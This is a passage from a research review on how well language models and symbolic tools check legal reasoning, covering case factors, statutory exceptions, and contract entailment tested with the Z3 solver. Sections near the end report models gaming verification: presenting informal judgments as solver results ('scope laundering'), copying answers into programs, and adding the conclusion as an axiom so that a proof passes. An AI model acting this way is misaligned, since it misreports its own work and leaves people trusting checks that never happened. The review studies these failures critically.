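An answer to the third task counted as correct only if its whole list of significant distinctions matched the solver's, so a model that found three out of four scored the same as one that found none. The very low scores on this task therefore don't mean that GPT-5 missed three quarters of the significant distinctions.

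Accumulated errors on single distinctions therefore explain some of the drop from the second task to the third. If a model gets single distinctions right 78.66 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four distinctions in a set right 38 percent of the time. Qwen scored 33.99 percent, which is close to that. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 72 percent for four distinctions and 52 percent for eight, the most that two four-factor cases can produce. It scored 23.32 percent, so accumulated errors do not explain its result. The pairs for the third task may have been harder, since the generator tailored them to each task. GPT-5 may also have interpreted the rules differently from the solver.

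Besides the discrepancy over issues, the second task is scored on two answers, one about emphasis and one about downplaying, but the printed prompt calls only for a verdict on significance. Random guessing would get both answers right a quarter of the time and the single verdict right half the time, so the non-thinking Qwen's score of 30.04 percent is hard to interpret.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* reports that four of the five reasoning models used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones, although the difference was negligible for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the third task. Zhang and Gray suggest that the models get caught in unproductive loops, but it is at least as likely that harder pairs take longer and also produce more mistakes. The thinking version of Qwen used the most tokens of any model and had the best score on the third task, while the version that answered without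 reasoning got nothing right on that task. A long reasoning trace is therefore at most a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have repeated the three tasks with newer models, so the scores show little about the results a lawyer would get today.

The solver is more useful than the models for checking a brief. Given the factors, it lists every significant distinction under its rules, and a person could compare that list with the distinctions the brief discusses. Zhang and Gray did not try this. Their models returned lists of codes, and their study used no written arguments. Applying the solver to prose would require an extraction step like the one in the previous section, with the same risk of misreading.

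### Whether the solver's answers are good law

A deterministic solver never misapplies its rules, but lawyers may disagree with the rules. For example, in one published reasoning trace, the current case had F18 (the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's), the precedent did not, and gpt-oss-120b called this distinction significant. Zhang and Gray count that as an error because the precedent had F22 (the defendant used invasive techniques), and in their diagram both factors lead to improper means, so the other side could downplay F18.

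The model was right, according to Bench-Capon's account of CATO. A lawyer can downplay a distinction by pointing to a sibling factor, meaning one directly under the same concern. If the other factors are no closer than cousins, the distinction is significant. F18 is evidence that the defendant used the information and F22 is evidence of how the defendant got it, so they are no closer than cousins.

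Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, is less strict and allows the reply whenever there is a common ancestor, though a closer one makes the reply more persuasive. Zhang and Gray's rules ignore distance, so a checker that used them would excuse a brief for omitting a distinction whenever even a distant ancestor allowed a reply, however weak a judge might find it.

The links are also open to dispute. When Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues turned CATO's hierarchy into a program that decides cases, they had to choose whether a product's uniqueness overrides a public disclosure. They decided that it does, reasoning that a unique product suggests few people noticed the disclosure, whereas Aleven had called the opposite result common sense.

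The first version of their program decided 25 of 32 real cases correctly. The plaintiff had won all seven cases that the program got wrong, and five of those involved a product that could be reverse-engineered. In the program, that fact alone defeated a claim to a trade secret, but the courts in those five cases had not treated it as decisive.

Researchers also disagree about whether the concerns in the middle of the hierarchy have any legal standing. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, quote Bench-Capon's view that they do not. In his view, judges have to resolve the issues because legislation and leading cases state them, but "knowledge engineers" created the concerns when trying to describe what judges do.

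Canavotto and Horty respond with an example of two children in a family. Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class, and one parent lets her have ice cream because she behaved at home. Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher. If folding clothes and making a bed both count as behaving at home, the other parent must follow Emma's case and give Max ice cream. If only the particular acts are considered, the children have nothing in common and the second parent is free to refuse. Canavotto and Horty think middle terms like "behaving at home" matter in reasoning about norms generally, but they concede that Bench-Capon may be right about trade secrets.

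This affects a checker because the concerns help determine which distinctions are significant. A lawyer who does not accept that bribery and deception belong under one heading has no reason to accept one as a substitute for the other.

### Could a hierarchy expose conflation?

A hierarchy might also reveal when a memo uses a factor for an issue it does not bear on. Suppose a memo argues that the defendant used improper means because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4). The memo confuses improper means with breach of confidence, which is a separate route to liability. The table by Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues has no path from F4 to improper means, so a program could flag the step if its input included the issue that the memo was using F4 to prove.

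Bench-Capon found similar faults in the output of an earlier system that generated every reply its definitions allowed. In one example, the precedent involved deception and the current case did not. The plaintiff could sensibly reply that the current defendant had bribed an employee, which is also an improper means. The system also generated the reply that the information's availability elsewhere cancelled out the deception in the precedent. Bench-Capon considers this implausible because the two factors "relate to entirely different concerns".

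Such a check could easily flag good arguments. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the defendants said others could easily duplicate the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court weighed that against the evidence that the recipe was a trade secret, and the plaintiff won. To fit the decision, Bench-Capon treats security measures as evidence of information's value as well as its secrecy. The table by Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues links them only to secrecy, so a program that relied on it would flag a lawyer's argument for confusing value with secrecy if the argument followed Bench-Capon's reading of *Mason*.

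The program could also miss real conflation if the hierarchy contains the same confusion. One of CATO's concerns is that the defendant obtained the information legitimately or could have done so, and F16 counts against a finding of improper means through this concern. A memo could argue that the defendant did nothing improper because the product could have been reverse-engineered, and the program would find a valid path. But in *Goldberg v. Medtronic* the court held that a company could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful means that it had not used. The court treated what the defendant could have done and what it did as separate questions, while the hierarchy puts them under one heading.

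No published test seems to have measured whether a factor hierarchy can catch conflation in a model's writing. Such a test could start with pairs of factors that models represent in similar ways. Zhang and Ashley found one such pair in addition to the two reverse-engineering factors. In two of their three models, the same internal feature was the best signal for both F24 (the information was available from public sources) and F27 (the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum). In the hierarchy, only F27 is evidence that the plaintiff failed to protect its secret.

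### Past cases without factor lists

All of this assumes that someone has already reduced the precedents to factors. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried to avoid that work by leaving past cases as ordinary text and listing factors only for the new case.

Their method extends an earlier one that turns past cases into a Dung framework. Each past case is an argument for its outcome, and one more argument, with no factors, stands for a default outcome. A case attacks another if it came out differently and has all of the other's factors plus at least one more. If several cases with the same outcome could attack, only those closest to the case being attacked do. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant precedents. The default outcome wins if its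 argument is in the grounded extension.

Their examples are credit card applications. Suppose the bank rejected one applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but a long, stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. If the default is approval, the rejected case attacks that default. The approved case is more specific and would therefore attack the rejected one, but the method removes it because the new applicant lacks two of its factors. The rejected case then defeats the default, and the method rejects the new applicant.

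In the new version, a language model reads the description of each past case and checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model identifies which of those factors the description contains. An ordinary program then builds the framework and computes the result. An agent whose case is irrelevant reveals nothing about it, which could matter where old files are confidential.

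The experiment used ten factors and 50 test sets. Each set had ten past cases written by a model, and five new cases with six to ten factors. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared the method with putting everything into a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue. The table shows the share of results that matched those of the original method applied to the true factors, when the default was rejection.

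| Model and method | New case has 6 factors | 8 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, single prompt | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, prompt with instructions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one agent per case | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with instructions | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, one agent per case | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

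Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as cases grow richer, but the models' bias towards answering yes can explain the improvement. A new case with all ten factors covers every possible past case, so the answer to the first question is always yes and the bias does no harm. At six factors, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, and the models accepted many irrelevant ones as relevant. With ten past cases in each set, the odds are about even that none is relevant to a six-factor case, and then the default is correct. A program that always gave the default answer would therefore be right at least half the time on average, well above the two models' 0.28 and 0.24.

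Legal disputes look closer to the six-factor end of the table. HYPO had thirteen dimensions, the forerunners of factors, and according to Bench-Capon its cases typically used no more than four or five. Even when a past case was relevant, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80 percent of the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may read the cases better. But at this error rate, a checker would cite irrelevant precedents against a brief, and a lawyer would have to read each one to find out which objections were real.

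## Exceptions that models miss when they apply statutory rules

Defeaters are often easier to find in a statute than in a collection of precedents, because the drafters have written many of them down. One subsection states a general rule, another makes an exception, and that exception may have its own exception. Combining the clauses correctly is the hard part, and language models have made systematic mistakes in doing so.

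### Exceptions to exceptions

The pattern is "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Let A mean that a case meets the conditions of the general rule, B that it falls under the exception, and C that something cancels the exception. The general rule then takes effect if

A and not (B and not C)

Section 11 of the British Nationality Act 1981 has this form. People became British citizens when the act came into force if they had been citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode in the UK (A). People in a certain group did not become citizens this way (B) unless they met a further condition (C).

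| A: general conditions met | B: in the excluded group | C: further condition met | Citizen under section 11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

An argument that leaves out the exception gives the wrong answer only in the second row, and one that includes the exception but leaves out C gives the wrong answer only in the third. Both arguments are missing a defeater, but they give the right answer for most people, so the error can go unnoticed until a case depends on the missing clause.

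The car dealer's case had the same structure, with infancy as B and ratification as C.

### How a program represents the chain

Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute and others developed, uses rules that can override one another. Section 11 needs four, where the arrow means "is normally a reason to conclude":

- r1: A ⇒ citizen
- r2: barred ⇒ not citizen
- r3: B ⇒ barred
- r4: C ⇒ not barred

The encoder also ranks r2 above r1 and r4 above r3. If A and B hold but C does not, r3 establishes the bar and r2 overrides r1, so the person is not a citizen. If C also holds, r4 overrides r3, so r2 does not apply and r1 makes the person a citizen. Replacing r4 with the shorter rule C ⇒ citizen would give citizenship to people who met the further condition but not the general ones.

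The best-known early encoding got the same result without ranking any rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, wrote section 11 as two Prolog rules. Simplified, they are:

- x is barred if B and not C
- x becomes a citizen if A and not (x is barred)

As in the murder example, "not" means that the program treats any statement it cannot prove as false. Sergot and colleagues found this natural for exceptions, since people usually assume that an exception doesn't apply unless someone can show that it does. But they warned that the assumption is unreasonable when relevant law may lie outside the program, and that it is "notoriously difficult" to find every provision that bears on a case.

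Translating section 1 of the act literally can also produce the wrong result. The section presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. The literal version makes the baby a citizen if the program cannot show that the baby was not born to such a parent. If both negatives mean "the program cannot prove it", then when the parents are unknown, the program finds no qualifying parent, concludes that there was none, and denies citizenship to a child the section protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user directly whether the parents failed to qualify.

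The same section has a gap. If the parents later come forward and neither qualifies, the reason for the child's citizenship no longer applies, but Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the act for this case.

Nguyen and Satoh (2026), in *PYTHEN*, describe a newer rule language that gives every rule its own list of exceptions. In one of their examples, a contract is voidable if a party was a minor or mentally incapable, unless it was for necessities. An exception can have a rule of its own, so section 11 takes two records:

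```
{"p": "becomes_citizen", "op": "ALL",
 "conditions": ["citizen_uk_colonies", "right_of_abode"],
 "exceptions": ["barred"]}

{"p": "barred", "op": "ALL",
 "conditions": ["in_excluded_group"],
 "exceptions": ["meets_further_condition"]}
```

PYTHEN checks exceptions first. To determine whether someone becomes a citizen, it first checks whether the bar to citizenship applies by searching the facts for the further condition that would defeat it. If the facts include that condition, the bar fails and the outcome depends on the general conditions.

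A lawyer who has never programmed can see from these records which exceptions the encoder included. But PYTHEN treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so a small difference in wording can disable a rule. In the paper's example on the European right to have personal data erased, the rule uses `consent_withdrawn` but the list of facts uses `consent_is_withdrawn`. The program needs another rule to connect the two. If an exception lacked such a link, the program would ignore it without warning. Nguyen and Satoh compare their syntax with that of PROLEG, an older system for Japanese law, but report no test of accuracy.

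### The Aethis benchmark

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested whether language models can follow such chains when they have the full text of the rules. All three are from Aethis, which develops an engine for applying encoded rules and is piloting it in UK immigration work, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The 225 scenarios covered four domains. Two were real requirements for British naturalisation, on knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and on English (43). The others were an invented law on certifying spacecraft crew (68) and an invented construction insurance policy (58). Each model received the rules and a list of facts, then output whether the person was eligible or the policy covered the claim. The leading models answered every naturalisation scenario correctly, but some had trouble with the spacecraft law.

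That law requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence should pass under the exemption for experience, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs. Simpson and colleagues think the models treated the exemption as if it depended on age. If so, the mistake is a small case of doctrinal conflation.

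In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In the other seven, it rejected eligible people. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong every time, so taking the most common answer from repeated runs would not have helped.

At least one of these errors was not a missed exception. The applicant was 60, had 999 hours and a licence, and wanted to fly an orbital mission. The mission cancelled the age exemption, but the applicant met the ordinary requirement and so did not need the exemption. Opus 4.6 still answered no. Checking that the model's reasoning mentions every exception would not catch this error, because the model could mention them all and still draw the wrong conclusion.

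Simpson and colleagues then revised the prompt, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. False negatives fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 people it should have rejected, including one with 499 hours. Its score dropped to 44 of 68. This was only one prompt, and a better one may exist. A planned comparison of three others had not taken place by July.

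In April, most of the original failures disappeared. The model names had not changed and nobody had announced an update.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 | – | 74/74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 | – | 72/74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | – | 56/58 | 74/74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68/68 | – | 74/74 |

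The April insurance test included 16 new scenarios. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes since March to silent updates by the model companies. That is plausible, but their test software had earlier cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as errors, and they withdrew another finding because they could not reproduce it. Whatever the cause, the March scores would have misled a buyer who still relied on them in April.

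### What the engine's perfect score means

The Aethis engine's score of 225 out of 225 shows that it agreed with its developers' rules, which were also the answer key. People had prepared these rules before the test, so the score doesn't measure how well a language model would write rules from a statute, which is how the company's product works. The engine also received the facts as a tidy list, whereas the facts of a real case would arrive in letters and forms.

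One of 20 harder insurance scenarios, added in April, shows why the answer key matters. The policy normally excludes damage done to reach a defective part, but restores this cover for projects worth at least £100 million. The claim concerned such damage on a £200 million project. The engine's answer was "not covered" because, under its rules, the claim failed a condition that applies before the restored cover. Three of the four model configurations answered "covered".

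Simpson and colleagues count the three answers as errors and point to a commentary in the policy that describes this gap in cover. But the expected answers came from an author who is not a lawyer, and no insurance specialist had checked them. The models' answer looks at least as natural as the expected one based on the policy's plain-English summary, so someone has to check the text when a model and an encoding disagree.

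A fairer test used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied an encoded rule to them. Simpson and colleagues chose three tasks because they involved combining several conditions, and drew the other six at random.

| System | Correct on the 3 chosen tasks (99 cases) | Correct on the 6 random tasks (850 cases) |
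|---|---|---|
| Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 804 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 | 796 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88 | 791 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 | 506 |

The engine's lead over the Claude models on the random tasks is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's low score on those tasks came largely from the prompt format. On one task it answered yes to 304 of 308 clauses, and removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score on the held-out half from 83 to 143 out of 154.

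The engine did much better than Sonnet on the chosen tasks, but its developers had seen those test cases while refining their instructions. The result is some evidence that separating the facts from the logic helps with rules that have several parts, but weaker evidence about chains of exceptions, because the tasks resemble them only loosely.

### Tying each exception to the words of the statute

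In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how models work out from a statute's text which clause overrides which, a step that the Aethis scenarios skipped. They call the typical fault "silent scope omission", in which a model applies the general rule and drops a nested exception without flagging the omission.

Researchers collected 2,290 items from Chinese law, American tax law, European data protection law and company policies. For each item, they drew a tree in which every part points to the exact words it came from. If a rule has an exception, the branch for the general rule must state that the exception does not apply, and the branch for the exception must state that it does. A program can then detect a general branch that lacks this condition. It would have more trouble if a model left the exception out of both branches, because the remaining tree would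 look complete.

Models often found the right words but attached them in the wrong place. On a scale from 0 to 1 for correct attachment, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on passages without exceptions, 0.18 with one layer of exceptions and 0.07 with exceptions to exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.13. The scoring is strict, but both models did worse as the exceptions became more deeply nested. Newer models have since replaced both.

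Chen and colleagues also added trees to the prompts for LegalBench questions to see whether they improved the answers.

| Model | Change where the statute contains an exception | Change where the exception is active in the case |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.5 points | +6.25 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −10.2 points | −4.2 points |

They conclude that trees help when the outcome depends on an exception. The table supports this for DeepSeek, although its accuracy on cases with active exceptions was still only 32 percent with the tree. For GPT-4o-mini, the trees still did harm, but less of it. A related DeepSeek model had selected the cases with active exceptions using trees, which may have favoured questions where trees were useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 also gained 4.2 points across the whole LegalBench test, far more than on the questions with exceptions, so handling exceptions better is unlikely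 to be the whole explanation.

### The cost of encoding law, and its errors

The main objection to encoding law is that it is slow and the result may be wrong. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. The complete program had about 500 rules. Later sections repeatedly required changes to earlier work. For example, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects who counts as the child's father. The program therefore had to record who was a parent on a given date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change.

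Language models have made this faster. When models wrote the first drafts, Chen and colleagues needed about 232 hours of expert time, or six minutes per item. But in a sample of 200 drafts, the experts had to correct the structure of 60 percent overall and 75 percent of those with nested exceptions, where a checker would most need the drafts to be reliable.

Before the experts discussed their differences, their own trees matched on how exceptions attach only 65.9 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness, but Chen and colleagues also marked 198 passages as ambiguous, mostly because the text did not settle how overlapping exceptions interact. Anyone encoding such a passage has to choose an answer or flag the doubt, and if the program outputs only a yes or no, its users will not see that a choice was made.

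People can also be poor judges of their own encodings. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) found in *Code-ifying the Law* that participants who turned a statute into software did not recognise the errors in their tools. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute, note that researchers increasingly question the value of translating law literally into code.

An accurate translation of a statute may still leave out law that is not in its text. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* points out that the 1986 program treated the act in isolation, contained no case law, and left vague terms such as "good character" to the user, whose view might differ from a court's. The legal scholar Philip Leith, who recalls the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, objected at the time that legal rules have unstated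 exceptions. Someone who encodes only the words of a statute will miss those exceptions.

The usual reply is that people can inspect an encoding once and then use it many times. Simpson and colleagues add that experts can write test cases with known answers and rerun them after every change. They concede that the engine will apply a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, and that the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

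This reply is convincing for rules that an agency applies to thousands of people, such as those on nationality or benefits. Careful review is practical there, and a mistake in the encoded rules will eventually produce a complaint that can be traced to a particular line. The reply is much less convincing for a lawyer with one memo about an unfamiliar statute. Reading the section twice would be quicker than encoding it, and the lawyer's encoding might contain the same misreading as the memo.

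### What formal checks offer as models improve

The accuracy argument for formal checks is getting weaker. Opus 4.6's spacecraft errors fell from seven to one in about a month, and GPT-5.4, set to reason briefly before answering, matched the engine on all 20 of the harder insurance scenarios. Stronger models also seem to gain less from the engine. On the LegalBench hearsay task, the engine raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 76.6 to 90.4 percent, but Opus 4.7's only from 83.0 to 86.2 percent.

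Simpson and colleagues say that their argument would be substantially weaker if a model by itself scored 95 percent on the 949 cases. Opus 4.7 already scored 92.6 percent, and stronger models have come out since.

An encoded rule still has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts until someone changes it. This consistency is useful to an agency that must treat similar applicants alike, but it also means that an error affects every applicant in the same position.

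The list of exceptions in an encoding may be more useful than the engine's verdict to someone reading a model's argument. Suppose a memo says that the seventeen-year-old can void the car contract as a minor. The PYTHEN rule for voidable contracts lists necessities as an exception. If the memo never discusses whether the car was a necessity, the reader can use the list to spot the omission, and the question is worth asking even if the memo's conclusion is correct.

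None of these studies tested that use. They scored yes-or-no answers or trees, not written arguments, and checking a memo would need an extraction step, as it does with factors. A program would also flag exceptions that are plainly irrelevant to the facts. But a person can dismiss these in seconds, while finding an exception that the memo never mentions means going back to the statute.

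## Contract clauses translated into logic to expose unstated assumptions

A memo about a contract usually rests on a few clauses, and its reader needs to know whether they support the conclusion. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this check in *Know Your Limits* to catch unsupported inferences. A language model translates a clause and a conclusion into logic, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from formal statements) tests whether the conclusion follows from the clause. The logic is deductive, so it can't represent defeasible conclusions, which new information can overturn.

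### Entailment as a satisfiability test

A set of statements is satisfiable if some possible situation makes all of them true. Let P be the clause and H the conclusion, or hypothesis. Wang and colleagues use three labels:

- Entailment: P and not-H together are unsatisfiable, so H is true whenever P is.
- Contradiction: P and H together are unsatisfiable.
- Neutral: both combinations are satisfiable, so P leaves H open.

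In one of their examples, the recipient of confidential information must use it "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. In simplified notation, for every item i and purpose p:

P: MayUse(i, p) → DisclosedFor(i, p)

H: MayUse(i, p) → Stated(p)

Suppose a company hands over its customer list so that the recipient can value the business, and the agreement never mentions a valuation. The recipient may use the list for the valuation, so P is true and H is false. If the agreement did mention the valuation, both would be true. The label is therefore neutral. The inference needs another premise:

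A: DisclosedFor(i, p) → Stated(p)

With A added, H follows from P. A counterexample would need a permitted use whose purpose the agreement doesn't state. But under P, that purpose must be the purpose of disclosure, and under A, the agreement states every purpose of disclosure.

The parties might well disagree about A if the company later emailed more data for a side project, even though many lawyers would accept A without question.

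### From the clause to the solver

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary text into a formal language. In this pipeline, the model first picks out the relevant parts of the clause and decides which expressions in the clause and hypothesis mean the same thing. It then translates both into first-order logic, the kind of notation used above, and writes out assumptions from the contractual context. Finally, it writes a Python program that runs the satisfiability tests in Z3, a widely used solver.

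Two of these steps can hide the gap that the method is supposed to expose. If the model conflates the purpose of disclosure with the stated purpose before the solver runs, P and H become the same formula. Z3 then reports entailment, and there is no extra assumption to inspect.

The model can also add the unstated assumption A as an axiom. Z3 again reports entailment, correctly, and a reader will discover the assumption only by reading the axioms. In one case, the clause only required a party to return materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions and a rule that obligations survive the agreement.

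### Relabelling real contracts

The clauses came from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements, each labelled against the same 17 hypotheses. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample under their stricter definitions. They moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, and made only 20 other changes. About a third of the examples originally labelled as entailment became neutral (71 of 210, calculated from the totals).

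The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but the totals in its table of labels add up to 500, and this difference is unexplained. The final dataset has 610 examples, which is compatible with the total of 500 if the researchers added 110 hypotheses, none of them neutral. The 295 neutral examples would then make up 48 percent of the dataset, the share the paper reports for the most common label.

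The added hypotheses are slight rewordings that the clause does settle. For example, one clause covers all information regardless of "the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The researchers labelled it as entailing that confidential information may include recorded information, but as neutral on whether it may include verbally conveyed information. The neutral label seems too strict, since speaking is a way of disclosing something.

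In a companion paper, *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) say that legally trained annotators made the original labels, and they treat the changes as reflecting a gap between legal interpretation and logic. But according to Koreeda and Manning, a computational linguistics researcher made the labels with help from crowd workers, and paralegals reviewed only the hypotheses.

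The original labels also applied to whole contracts, while the relabelled premises are short passages. If another clause stated the purpose of disclosure, the original label would be correct even under the strict definition. Koreeda and Manning also found that in 7 percent of contract-hypothesis pairs, an exception appeared away from the general rule, sometimes pages away. A solver given only the general rule could report an entailment that the exception defeats.

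Two annotators agreed on 81.0 percent of the strict labels. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.627. They disagreed mostly about whether an example was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases.

The guideline also doesn't always match the satisfiability test. It treats the step from "may disclose to affiliates" to "may disclose" as neutral because the conclusion drops a restriction. But if "may disclose" means "may disclose to someone", the conclusion follows, and a solver would lose a point for reporting this.

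### Five models, with and without the solver

The table compares labels the model gave when simply asked, labels it worked out from the translated formulas, and labels Z3 worked out from those formulas. The error columns give shares of all examples, not just the neutral ones.

| Model | Accuracy: plain prompt | Accuracy: model reasons over logic | Accuracy: Z3 | Neutral called entailed: plain prompt | Neutral called entailed: Z3 | Unusable programs |
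|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% | 28.7% |

The solver reduced unsupported entailments for every model. Claude called about two in five neutral examples entailed with a plain prompt, but only about one in twelve with the solver.

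But the solver improved overall accuracy only for Claude. Part of the reason is that some programs still didn't work after three rounds of repair. With the other four models, the solver also misclassified entailments as neutral in 14.9 to 27.3 percent of all examples. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48 percent, higher than the solver with DeepSeek or Llama.

In Claude's solver results, the listed types of error add up to 12.0 percent of examples, but the overall error rate is 25.5 percent. Unusable programs don't explain the gap, because Claude produced none. If the smaller figure is right, the solver made fewer errors than Claude did when reasoning over the logic itself. The ranking of those two methods is therefore uncertain, and the 3.9 percent may be too low. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, so the direction of the errors is more informative than the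 scores.

### Scope laundering

When prompted to reason over the logic, the models were supposed to report the result of running the solver. They often reported entailment or contradiction without running anything, and Z3 returned neutral when the researchers ran the code. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because an informal judgment looks like a formal result. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, though excluding invalid inputs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent.

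An answer that the model reached informally but presented as the solver's may still be correct. Z3 also returns neutral when the translation has left out something the clause says, and then the model's informal reading could be the better one. But the reader can't treat that answer as the result of a formal check. Running the program separately and keeping its code and output solves this problem. Without them, the reader can't verify a memo's claim that a solver confirmed the reasoning.

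Even running the program can add nothing if the program already contains the answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. In 85 percent of the attempts, the model solved at least some of the puzzle in its reasoning before writing the program. Most programs then computed the answer afresh, but 9 percent of those that ran copied some or all of it from the reasoning, and 47 programs just printed it. Withholding the puzzle's values until the program ran removed nearly all of this behaviour without reducing accuracy. Withholding information would be harder with a contract, because the model has to interpret the wording itself.

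A model can also make a proof succeed by adding axioms. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. When the models translated and proved in one pass, the paper found no systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. When the translation was fixed before the proof began, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. Comparing the proof with the fixed translation exposes these axioms, but not DeepSeek-R1's typical error, which was to mistranslate a premise.

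Wang and colleagues describe two further failures. In implicit constraint blindness, the model overlooks a constraint in the formulas and misses an entailment or contradiction that Z3 finds. This was rare, at 0.7 to 4.4 percent. In program synthesis failures, the model writes faulty Z3 code, for example by mixing up types of object. If the program crashes, this is the least dangerous failure, because the user can see that the check didn't happen.

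### Translations that run but misstate the law

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a way to find translation errors without a reference translation. A model translated a Texas statutory rule into logic, the logic back into English, and the English into logic again. Z3 then tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two versions were equivalent for 44.7 percent of 150 traffic rules at first, and for 85.3 percent after the model located and repaired faulty steps.

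A match between the two translations is some evidence that the first is faithful, but not strong evidence, because a condition dropped in the first translation will also be missing from the English made from it and from the second translation. A small language model judged the original and reconstructed English to be unrelated or contradictory for about 16 percent of the matching rules, though that model is unreliable on legal text. Exceptions were among the recurring problems that no repair method solved.

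A legal expert can find errors that such tests miss. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had AI agents encode European data protection law and review one another's work. People then examined 120 of the results. In one scenario, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to assess its machine operators. The law lets the provider process their medical data, but the encoded rule applied that permission to the whole assessment programme, so it also allowed the employer to use anxiety scores and medication records for staffing.

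This is doctrinal conflation, because the rule gives employers a permission that the law gives to health professionals. The rule was well formed and the program applied it correctly, so a solver could not detect the error. Finding it required knowing that the law assesses each organisation separately.

### Contradictory and missing facts in tax cases

A deductive check will accept any conclusion H if the premises P contradict one another, because P and not-H are then unsatisfiable, which means P entails H. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used a prover to revise answers to logic problems, and 41 of the 52 wrong revisions came from contradictory premises. A checker should therefore test P for consistency first, as Wang and colleagues did.

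A different weakness of language models is that they may not react to a contradiction at all. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) started with 91 American tax cases. They made 78 variants that lacked a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, and 108 that contained a contradiction, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. Six models could return the tax due, or a null value if the facts didn't settle it. In a separate call, each model checked whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, without calculating the tax.

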